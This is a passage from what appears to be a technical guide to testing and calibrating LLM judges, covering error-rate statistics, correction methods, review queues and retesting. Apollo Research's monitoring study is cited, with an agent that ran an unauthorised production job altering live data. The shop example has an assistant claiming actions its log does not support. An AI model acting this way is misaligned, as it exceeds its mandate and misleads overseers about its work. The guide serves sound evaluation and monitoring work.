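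A pass mark should therefore apply to the lower end of the interval. If the shop requires a catch rate above 80%, 45 catches out of 50 faulty items are not enough, because the interval starts at 79%. The judge needs 46. But a good judge, with a true catch rate of 90%, would fail this test 57% of the time. With 200 faulty items, a judge needs 172 catches to pass, and the same good judge would do so about 97% of the time.

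### Comparing two candidates on the same items

When two judges grade the same 50 faulty replies, only the replies that exactly one of them catches help to distinguish the judges. In both columns below, judge A catches 45 and judge B catches 40.

| | Judges that often differ | Judges that rarely differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch it | 38 | 40 |
| Only A catches it | 7 | 5 |
| Only B catches it | 2 | 0 |
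| Neither catches it | 3 | 5 |
| p-value | 0.11 | 0.03 |

If the judges were equally good, each reply on which they differ would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The p-value measures how surprising the actual split would then be. Arawjo's simulations favour a version called McNemar's mid-p test, which calculates

p = 2 × P(X ≤ b) − P(X = b),

where b is the smaller of the two counts and X is the number of heads in as many tosses as there are differences. A 7–2 split is fairly common by chance and a 5–0 split is not, so the same five-reply lead is better evidence in the second column.

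The size of the lead is uncertain in both cases. For the difference between two catch rates on the same items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each count of items that only one judge caught and two to the total number of items, then applies the usual formula. The interval runs from −3 to 22 percentage points in the first column and from about 0 to 19 in the second. The shop should make the same comparison on acceptable replies, since judge A may catch more bad replies only because it fails more replies overall.

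When a team compares many candidates on a small test set, the top scorer is often not the best one. Arawjo compared eight prompts for a small model that sorts support tickets, using random sets of 20 tickets from a pool of 120. In 43% of these sets, the prompt with the highest score was not the best on the full pool. A careful statistical comparison of all 28 pairs of prompts ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of the sets of 20, but in 97% of the sets of 80. A team testing ten judge configurations on 20 faulty items is in much the same position. It can drop the clearly bad configurations, but it needs fresh items to choose among the rest.

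### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Jain and colleagues' correction starts by reversing the formula for the measured pass rate. With q for the measured pass rate, c for the catch rate, t for the true pass rate (the share of acceptable work that the judge passes) and g for the true share of acceptable work, that formula is

q = t × g + (1 − c)(1 − g).

Solving for g gives

g = (q + c − 1) / (t + c − 1).

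Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and its denominator is Youden's J. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the assistant's replies and the judge's true pass rate is 95%. If its catch rate is 70%, the true share of acceptable replies is 0.50/0.65, or 77%. If its catch rate is 40%, the share is only 0.20/0.35, or 57%, so a decent assistant and a poor one can both get an 80% pass rate.

A small test set can't tell these cases apart very well. If the 70% came from 14 catches in 20 faulty replies, the catch rate could be anywhere from 48% to 85%, and the corrected share anywhere from 65% to 81%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected share, including the uncertainty in t and c:

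variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − g)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + g² × t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t + c − 1)².

Here n is the number of items the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of faulty and acceptable items with human labels. Grading more items with the judge shrinks only the first term. In simulations with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled items, the interval based on this formula contained the true share about 95% of the time, while the interval around the uncorrected pass rate almost never did.

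Human labels can be used to correct a judge's errors or to estimate the assistant's quality directly, without a judge. If the judge is weak, correcting it can take more labels than estimating quality directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods for seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The direct estimate was more precise for all seven, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to making correction the better choice. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for correction to be better.

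Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that uses the same labels more efficiently. It measures the judge's average error on a random labelled sample and subtracts it:

g = judge's pass rate on all items − (judge's pass rate on the sample − people's pass rate on the sample).

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 replies, and on 300 of them it passes 81% while people pass 77%. Subtracting the 4-point difference from 80% gives an estimate of 76%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a lower variance in large samples than the correction from error rates. Their formulas give the number of random labels the shop would need for an interval ten points wide, if 77% of replies are acceptable, the judge's true pass rate is 95% and it grades a very large number of replies.

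| Method | Catch rate 70% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 273 | 273 |
| Correction from error rates | 309 | 122 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 164 | 94 |

Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample drawn at random from the replies the shop wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show that its estimates become biased when the labelled set has a different share of good work from those replies, as any set with extra faults does. The older correction, which uses the judge's error rates, still works in that case, provided those rates stay the same. A shop should therefore use prediction-powered inference if its labelled sample is random, and the older correction if the sample contains extra faults.

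### When the correction fails

Because the formula divides by J, the corrected figure becomes less reliable as J shrinks and is undefined when J is zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge does better than guessing. Small samples can push the estimate below 0% or above 100%, but so can a change in the judge's error rates since the test.

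A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems it compares. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark biology answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, against 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
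|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, one set of error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared error rates made a wrong conclusion much worse, and the narrow interval made it look certain. Separate error rates removed that false certainty, but the estimate was too imprecise to use. Only the last method got the direction of the difference right, and it still overstated the lead threefold.

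Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. A difference close to zero is reassuring but doesn't prove that the error rates match. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero. The two models were truly 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Labelling answers from both models costs twice as much, but without those labels the shop can't know whether sharing the correction was safe.

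No correction was possible in the ordering agent's case because the quality check had reported no failures and caught no faults, which left both the numerator and the denominator at zero. The judge model had flagged many problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. But the software did not use the judge's scores, and recorded a failure only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues found this by tracing how the software reached its verdict. Sending a few known faults through the whole system before launch would also have revealed the problem.

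### Why rare faults lead to mostly false alarms

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is faulty, and the judge catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of good replies. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are faulty and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 2,093 flags, or 4.5%, point to a real fault. This share is called precision:

precision = (catch rate × share faulty) / (catch rate × share faulty + false alarm rate × share acceptable).

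The same judge would have a precision of 84% if one reply in ten were faulty, and 32% if one in a hundred were. Precision measured on a test set with many planted faults is therefore a poor guide to precision in the review queue after launch. The team should measure the catch rate and false alarm rate on the test set, then use them to calculate precision for a realistic share of faults.

If one item in 1,000 is faulty, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the flags to be right. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,000 acceptable items with no false alarms. So testing for rare faults requires many acceptable items as well as enough faulty ones.

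Estimates of how common something is have the same problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so its false match rate could be anywhere between 1% and 9%. If such a judge called 5% of pairs similar, the true share could be 4% or zero. The study accounted for this uncertainty by resampling the error rates when it calculated its intervals, but it had to assume that the rates were the same for all 65,704 pairs.

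### MagicSchool's review queue

MagicSchool's 21 judges had exactly this problem. Over six months and 2.5 million evaluations, they reported 140,000 failures, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes:

- A judge could run up to five times on the same response, and the response went to the main queue only if every run failed it. The first pass ended the process, which kept costs close to those of a single run.
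- Each judge got the model that suited it best, chosen together with the number of runs.
- The rubrics became more lenient. Depending on the judge, a failure had to be unambiguous, had to affect most of the response, or had to show in the response as a whole instead of in one item on a checklist.

They measured the effect on two synthetic test sets. They used 2,482 varied cases to measure how often the judges raised a flag, and 570 human-reviewed severe failures to check whether the judges still caught them.

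| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that pointed to a real failure | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, lowest judge | 73% | 100% |

The smaller queue is a real achievement, but precision varied more between judges than the average suggests. Two judges that look for cut-off or malformed responses produced 30 of the 43 correct flags and raised no false ones. The other 19 judges raised 58 flags, of which only 13 were correct (22%). According to the paper's text, all 20 flags for incomplete answers were false, but according to the note under one table, they were true. The text must be right, because adding those 20 to the two judges' 30 would give at least 50 correct flags, more than the 43 reported.

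Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases they used to report the results, so precision on new cases may be lower. They also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. The 21 judges exclude five others, which check whether responses follow long lists of instructions and still flagged 2% to 21% of cases.

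The judges caught every severe failure, but each had only 12 to 79 severe cases, so the lower end of the interval for its catch rate is between 73.5% and 95.4%. The cases were also deliberately unmistakable. Failing a response only when every run fails it does little harm if each run is nearly certain to catch the fault. But if each run catches a fault 90% of the time, at least one of five independent runs will miss it 41% of the time, and the response will pass. Runs of the same judge are rarely independent, so the real loss is probably smaller, but neither test set measures it. MagicSchool can accept this loss because its judges inform product decisions and a separate system handles urgent dangers to students. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would not suit frontline moderation.

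### Why a severity cutoff doesn't carry over to another judge

Many teams have the judge score severity and send everything above a cutoff for review. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026) tested 16 models on this task by having them score 2,904 records of coding agents, with inserted failures, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). The table shows two of the cases. In the first, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the second, an agent saved a website token that is public by design.

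| Judge | Unauthorised production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

With a cutoff of 7, GPT-5.4 flags only the serious case, as it should. Opus flags neither, and GPT-5.5 flags both. Opus would get both cases right with a cutoff of 5. No cutoff would separate the two cases for GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6, because each gave both the same score.

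Apollo Research measures the order and level of a judge's scores separately. Rank correlation shows whether the judge puts cases in the right order, which is enough to find the worst 50. Average error in points shows whether its scores are at the right level, which matters when every score above 8 triggers a review. Running the same judge again barely reduced this error for most models. Averaging scores from different companies' models worked better, since some were too harsh where others were too lenient.

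The reference scores came from a group of models that were told about the inserted failures, so the errors measure how far each judge's scores are from that group's. Apollo's researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with the reference scores in 99. How much higher or lower one judge scores than another doesn't depend on the reference.

A team that changes its judge should therefore set the cutoff again on labelled items. If it has no labelled items, it can run both judges on the same recent work and choose the cutoff at which the new judge flags the same share as the old one. This keeps the queue the same size but doesn't ensure the right items are in it.

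### Setting pass marks from the cost of each error

The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on what each costs and how common faults are. For two judges where one catches more faults and raises more false alarms, the break-even point is

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (extra false alarm rate / extra catch rate) × (share acceptable / share faulty).

A stricter judge is worth using if the misses it prevents would do more harm than the false alarms it adds. Collot and colleagues' judge A caught 16 more safety violations than judge B but raised 64 more false alarms, on a set where 8.3% of responses were violations. Judge A is therefore the better choice on that set if a miss is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% of responses were violations and the judges' error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be more than 36 times as harmful,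 because there would be more good responses to flag by mistake for every violation caught.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the cutoff that gives the highest J. That is sensible for comparing systems, but J gives the two error rates equal weight. In a review queue, this means treating a miss as (share acceptable / share faulty) times as bad as a false alarm, or 999 times as bad when one item in 1,000 is faulty. That ratio may be right for a threat to a student's safety but is surely wrong for clumsy wording.

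Universal thresholds for kappa or correlation don't account for any of this. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch published the best-known scale, which labels a kappa above 0.60 "substantial", but they described its divisions as arbitrary. Arawjo offers a better reason for aiming at 0.61. At roughly that level of agreement, adding a judge's scores to human labels is as useful as having about one and a half times as many labels, while below about 0.41 the judge adds too little to justify using it. This reasoning applies to estimating averages with a correction, not to checking whether the judge catches enough rare faults.

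Uncorrected scores can mislead even when kappa is high. In Arawjo's simulations with biased judges, a kappa of 0.81 on pass-or-fail items still meant that the test found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, when it should have done so only 5% of the time. With enough items, even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant. In another example with invented data, a judge's scores agreed closely with people's (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but showed no benefit from a plainer writing style, because the judge rewarded length and the plainer texts were shorter. After a correction based on 15 human labels for each style, the plainer style scored 1.4 points higher on a 25-point scale, close to the true gain of 1.5.

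## Running the tests as one procedure

Tests that need no human labels should come first, because the order of the tests determines how much a team spends on candidates it later rejects. Running a judge is much cheaper than collecting human labels. At the $2.50 per million input tokens that Norman and colleagues list for GPT-5.4 in April 2026, 1,000 gradings with 3,000-token prompts cost $7.50, plus the price of the judge's output. Three people who each spend a minute on each of 400 replies need 20 hours in total. Jain and colleagues' regression correction for lenient judges relied on about 200 person-hours of labelling, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page at the National University of Singapore.

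### From format checks to the real decision

A sensible order for most teams is:

1. Run the judge several times on a few hundred unlabelled items. Count the unreadable verdicts and the verdicts that change. If the judge compares answers, swap their order too.
2. Compare its verdicts with held-out human labels. The solve-then-grade test can use the same items.
3. Make harmless and harmful edits to work that the judge has already graded.
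4. Test whether its verdicts follow the rubric.
5. Test it on unsupported claims, then on misleading notes and labels if its prompt will contain any.
6. Try it on the decision it is meant to inform, without acting on its verdicts.

A test that takes little work to set up can run earlier. If the shop already has a script that changes "30 days" to other periods, it can test the judge on twenty altered replies on the first day.

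Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* why output format should be tested first. They held back any judge with more than 1% unreadable verdicts. Devstral Small 2 wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting marks that the software did not accept, so they calculated no other results for it. An earlier candidate, GPT-OSS-20B, chose the better answer 98% of the time with one prompt, but 33 of its 612 verdicts were unreadable. Either problem might take an hour to fix, and it is better to find it before paying for labels.

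The first step should also include odd inputs. When Usami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of identical answers, it correctly called a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary text but picked a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or blank answers.

### One candidate from start to finish

Suppose the shop's candidate judge must pass a reply only if everything the reply says about returns is true, including what the assistant claims to have done. The judge sees the customer's question, the reply, the policy and the log of the assistant's actions. The shop sets its pass marks before the first run. At least 99% of verdicts must be readable. On the labelled replies, the 95% intervals must lie above 80% for the catch rate and below 10% for the false alarm rate. The judge must catch at least 46 of the 50 planted faults in each set, and it may change its verdict on, or fail, no more than 5 of the 50 matching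 sound copies.

The only oddity in the first step is that the candidate passes blank replies, because they contain nothing false. The shop sets its software to fail those without calling the judge. The candidate then does well on the labelled replies, the edits and the rubric test, which uses friendly, accurate replies that leave out the condition about wear.

The candidate fails the skepticism test, catching only 22 of 50 replies that claim an action the log doesn't support. The labelled set could not have revealed this weakness, because only 4 of its 100 faulty replies contained such a claim. The candidate could miss all four and still catch 91 of the 100.

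The shop stops there and doesn't run the test with misleading notes. A developer reads the judge's reasons for the 28 misses and finds that most quote the assistant's own message as evidence. The developer adds one instruction to the judge's prompt: count an action as done only if the log contains a successful response from the shop's system. With this instruction, the judge catches 49 of the same 50 faults, but the repaired version still needs testing on new faults.

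A colleague who hasn't seen the new prompt therefore builds 50 new pairs with different actions and wording. The instruction may also have changed the judge's other verdicts, so the shop repeats the earlier steps with 400 newly labelled replies and new edits.

| Test | First version | Repaired version, new items |
|---|---|---|
| Readable verdicts | 995 of 1,000 | 998 of 1,000 |
| Pairs of repeat runs that agree | 97% | 96% |
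| Faulty replies caught | 91 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Acceptable replies failed | 12 of 300 | 18 of 300 |
| Wrong return periods caught | 48 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Verdicts changed by harmless edits | 2 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Missing return conditions caught | 47 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Unsupported claims caught | **22 of 50** | 47 of 50 |
| Supported claims failed | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | not run | 3 of 100 |

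The repaired version meets every mark. Its false alarm rate is 6%, with an interval from 3.8% to 9.3%. The increase from 4% could be due to chance or to harder items in the new set. The new items already have labels, so the shop can find out with little extra work by running the old prompt on them.

A long series of tests will also reject some good judges. If a good judge has a 95% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it has only a 66% chance of passing them all. Larger test sets reduce this risk, as does rejecting candidates only when they fail the tests that matter most to the decision.

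Repeated repairs increase the risk that a judge that is too weak will pass by chance. If it has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts, even with fresh items every time. The shop should decide in advance how many repairs it will allow.

The last step is a trial on the real decision. The shop hopes to use the judge to choose which of the assistant's 2,000 daily replies its staff should check, and they have time for 120. If 5% of the replies are faulty and the judge's new error rates hold, it will flag 92 faulty replies and 114 good ones. The judge has passed every earlier test, but 206 replies a day are more than the staff can check. The shop could still use it to compare versions of the assistant before launch, where nobody has to read every flagged reply.

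### Judges that pass the tests and don't help

Usami and colleagues' main experiment shows the same gap between passing tests and being useful. They liken a judge's preference between two identical answers to dark current, the signal a light sensor produces in darkness. Each of 102 items from RewardBench 2 supplied a pair of identical answers and a pair of answers of similar length, one of which the benchmark marked as better. They considered a judge useful if the lower bound on its success rate with the second kind of pair was at least 75%, counting ties as failures.

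| Judge and prompt | Picked a winner between identical answers | Picked the better answer | Lower bound | Ties, of 204 verdicts | Wrong choices, of 204 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | 14 | 28 |

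Both judges scored perfectly on identical answers with either prompt, but so would a judge that always called a tie. With the strict prompt, both fell short of the usefulness mark, Qwen2.5 by 21 points and Qwen3.6 by only half a point, which hardly counts against it.

Whether the strict prompt is worse than the neutral one for Qwen2.5 depends on what happens after a tie. It produced 66 more ties and 19 fewer wrong choices. Ignoring one unreadable verdict, the strict prompt is better if a wrong choice is more than about three and a half times as bad as a tie. That could be true if a person settles each tie, but not if software has to pick a winner. For Qwen3.6, the strict prompt increased both ties and wrong choices, so it was worse however the two are weighted.

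Two newer judges, Qwen3.8 and GPT-OSS-120B, passed the usefulness mark on the same items with both prompts. With the neutral prompt, however, GPT-OSS-120B picked a winner between identical answers in 2 of 102 cases, and the sample was too small to show that the true rate was below the 5% limit. Usami and colleagues rightly treat this as missing evidence, not proof of a fault.

A judge can also pass overall but be weak in one area. On 485 other items, Qwen3.5-35B met both marks, and with the strict prompt it picked the better answer 80% of the time, but only 38% of the time on items that required following precise instructions. The 38% would matter more to a team whose rubric has many exact conditions.

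A judge's accuracy may also be a poor guide to its value in training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained small models on medical and scientific questions with rewards from a judge that either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings matched the reference labels less often than the true-or-false verdicts did in all four settings. Yet models trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons.

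This is probably because, in this kind of training, the model learns from differences between several answers to the same question. True-or-false verdicts often give those answers the same total, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings.

This evidence is weaker than it appears from the count. Across both judges, ratings won 10 of 16 comparisons, and many of the gaps were small relative to the variation between runs. The comparisons also came from only eight pairs of training setups, each tested on two sets of questions. Three models supplied the reference labels, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained models. Still, the study gives a team good reason to try a judge in a small training run rather than choose it by accuracy alone.

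The best output format for training may also be wrong for catching faults. Zhang and colleagues trained the best models in 12 of 16 settings when the judge gave its verdict before its reasons. But that order made the judges more lenient than when they gave reasons first, so they caught fewer unmet criteria.

The same judge can help with one decision and harm another, which only a trial on the actual task would reveal. Zhang and colleagues had judges pick the best of several finished answers, and the chosen answer beat a single attempt in all 32 settings. The average gain was 7.8 points with 4 answers to choose from and 17.2 points with 40. They also had judges choose among half-written answers, which the model then continued. On science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 without a judge and between 40.5 and 51.0 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, depending on how many continuations the judge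 could choose from.

### How the published procedures compare

Norman and colleagues' Minimum Viable Validation Protocol has five steps:

1. Report a chance-corrected measure of agreement as the main figure.
2. Swap the order of the answers and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
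5. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10.

The steps are clear, and they are inexpensive because public benchmarks already have labels. But the protocol sets only one limit on a judge's results, for position bias in the last step, and a poor judge can meet it. GPT-4o-mini was well within the limit on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench its kappa was only 0.325 and its verdicts often changed when the answers swapped places. A team should also set limits for agreement and the flip rate, and should apply the position bias limit however repeatable the judge's verdicts are.

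Google published a three-part audit in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes the parts as repeat runs, chance-corrected agreement with experts, and the use of several judges. In the last part, each criterion gets its own judge and at least two models judge the same work. Google suggests that a team can use the models' agreement to help notice, without immediate human review, when its evaluations get worse. Sudden disagreement is a useful sign that they have, but steady agreement is weaker evidence that they haven't, because judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. Google also warns about biases towards long answers and particular positions, but none of the three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, tests for these directly.

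The broadest document is *Best Practice* (July 2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. It wrote the document for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, so validating a judge is only a small part of it. The Network recommends that evaluators compare the judge with people on a representative sample, check it for bias and calibration, and start with small runs. It also recommends that they consider whether to automate grading at all, since a team that has already chosen a judge may gradually start measuring whatever the judge can score easily.

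For a judge, most of the labels usually belong in the held-out set. The document instead suggests using 70% to 80% of items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. With that split, if the shop labels 500 random replies and 5% are faulty, the held-out set would contain only five to eight faulty ones. The Network does note that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages.

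| | Norman and colleagues | Google's audit | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | No | No | Small runs to find errors |
| Repeat runs | At least three | Yes | Of the evaluated model |
| Order swap | Yes | No | General check for bias |
| Agreement with people | On public benchmarks | With experts | On a representative sample |
| Planted faults | No | No | No |
| Rubric adherence | No | Separate judges, but no test | No |
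| Unsupported claims and misleading notes | No | No | No |
| Trial on the real decision | No | No | No |
| Records | No | No | Judge logs, versions and settings |

The Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary draft practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft, released in January 2026 and open for comment until March 31. The Network still linked to that draft in July. Princeton University's comments on the draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective alongside accuracy. That advice concerns the models under evaluation, but it applies equally well to judges.

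None of the three procedures in the table would have caught the shop's failure on refund claims, unless the sample of human labels happened to include many such claims. The procedures are a reasonable first half of a validation, but the rest depends on the task, which is probably why general guidance leaves it out.

### What to record

A team that can't say exactly what it tested can't tell later whether the judge has changed. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, provide a template for this record: 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial stage, the final judge and its evaluation. For the shop, the most useful entries would be:

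- the model's version and size, the date of access and all sampling settings
- the full prompt, and how the software turns the judge's output into a score
- every model, prompt and setting the team tried, with results if possible
- the rule for when to stop making changes
- the results for each kind of item as well as the average
- the harm that a wrong verdict could do
- the plan for retesting the judge and eventually retiring it

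The entries on discarded versions and the stopping rule are easy to skip, but they show how many attempts it took to pass. Chehbouni and colleagues also recommend a small pilot that mixes random cases with difficult ones. They don't set pass marks, because what counts as good enough depends on the task. The cards therefore can't replace the tests, since a team could fill in all five for a bad judge.

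The judge's raw output belongs in the record too. When Yang and colleagues had a very small judge debate a much stronger one, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software didn't save the raw text or record which unreadable verdicts it had replaced with default ones, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of items, the number of readable verdicts, the treatment of ties and the rule for unreadable output.

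Human labels are more useful when they include reasons. In Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, each example holds the input, the output, a person's verdict and a short rationale. In one example, the person fails a slogan for a children's brand because it is too formal for the audience. When a judge disagrees with the person's verdict, a developer can use the rationale to see what the judge overlooked.

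### Fixing the version and deciding when to test again

The shop's results apply to one judge configuration, so the shop should request a specific model version instead of whichever one the vendor offers. This makes surprises like MagicSchool's sudden drop in pass rate after a vendor's upgrade less likely, but doesn't rule them out. Usami and colleagues could confirm only the model name that a hosted service reported, not that the model behind the name stayed the same.

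A newer or larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring versions in two series, four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2, on three sets of comparisons. Only two of the 18 steps between versions brought a statistically reliable change in accuracy, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. The largest Qwen3 model did better than the smallest on two datasets and slightly worse on the other two.

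| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (misleading comparisons) | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM (general comparisons) | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict (scored answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The two declines could be chance, but they don't support assuming that an upgrade will help. The newest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places.

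Two versions with similar accuracy are not necessarily interchangeable either. If each is right on 85% of pass-or-fail items, they could disagree on as many as 30%, because they may be wrong about different ones. One might miss faults while the other raises false alarms. The shop should run the old and new versions on the same labelled items and compare their rates of missed faults and false alarms before switching. It can reuse its held-out set for this if nobody has adjusted the prompt to fit those items.

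A small addition to the prompt can change a judge's verdicts. In a test on 32 coding items, Usami and colleagues showed Qwen3.8 an extra reference solution that it was not allowed to choose. It then picked the correct program over a faulty one 98% of the time, up from 92%, but called a tie between two equally correct programs 86% of the time, down from 100%.

Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, however. The shop can choose tests according to what changed:

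| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider or reasoning setting | All the tests, with the old and new judges on the same items |
| Wording of the prompt or rubric | All the tests, with new held-out items if the change followed a look at the old results |
| Number of criteria per call, or added reference material | Repeat runs, labelled agreement and rubric tests |
| Parser | The stored raw outputs, with no new calls to the judge |
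| New version of the assistant | Labelled agreement on a sample of its replies |
| New returns policy | Labelled agreement and planted faults, with labels that match the new policy |
| No known change | A fixed set of items, every week |

The weekly check guards against changes that the vendor doesn't announce. Suppose the shop stores the judge's verdicts on 200 items and has it grade the same items again each Monday. Two runs of the judge disagree on 4% of items, so about eight verdicts should differ from the stored ones. If 20 differ, chance is very unlikely to be the cause, and the shop should stop relying on new verdicts until it has repeated the labelled test. At least half of the 200 items should be faulty, because if the judge has become more lenient, its verdicts will change mainly on those.

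When a vendor announces that it will retire the judge model, the shop should run the replacement alongside it while both are available. Once the old model is gone, it can't grade new items, and a change in the pass rate could come from either the assistant or the judge.
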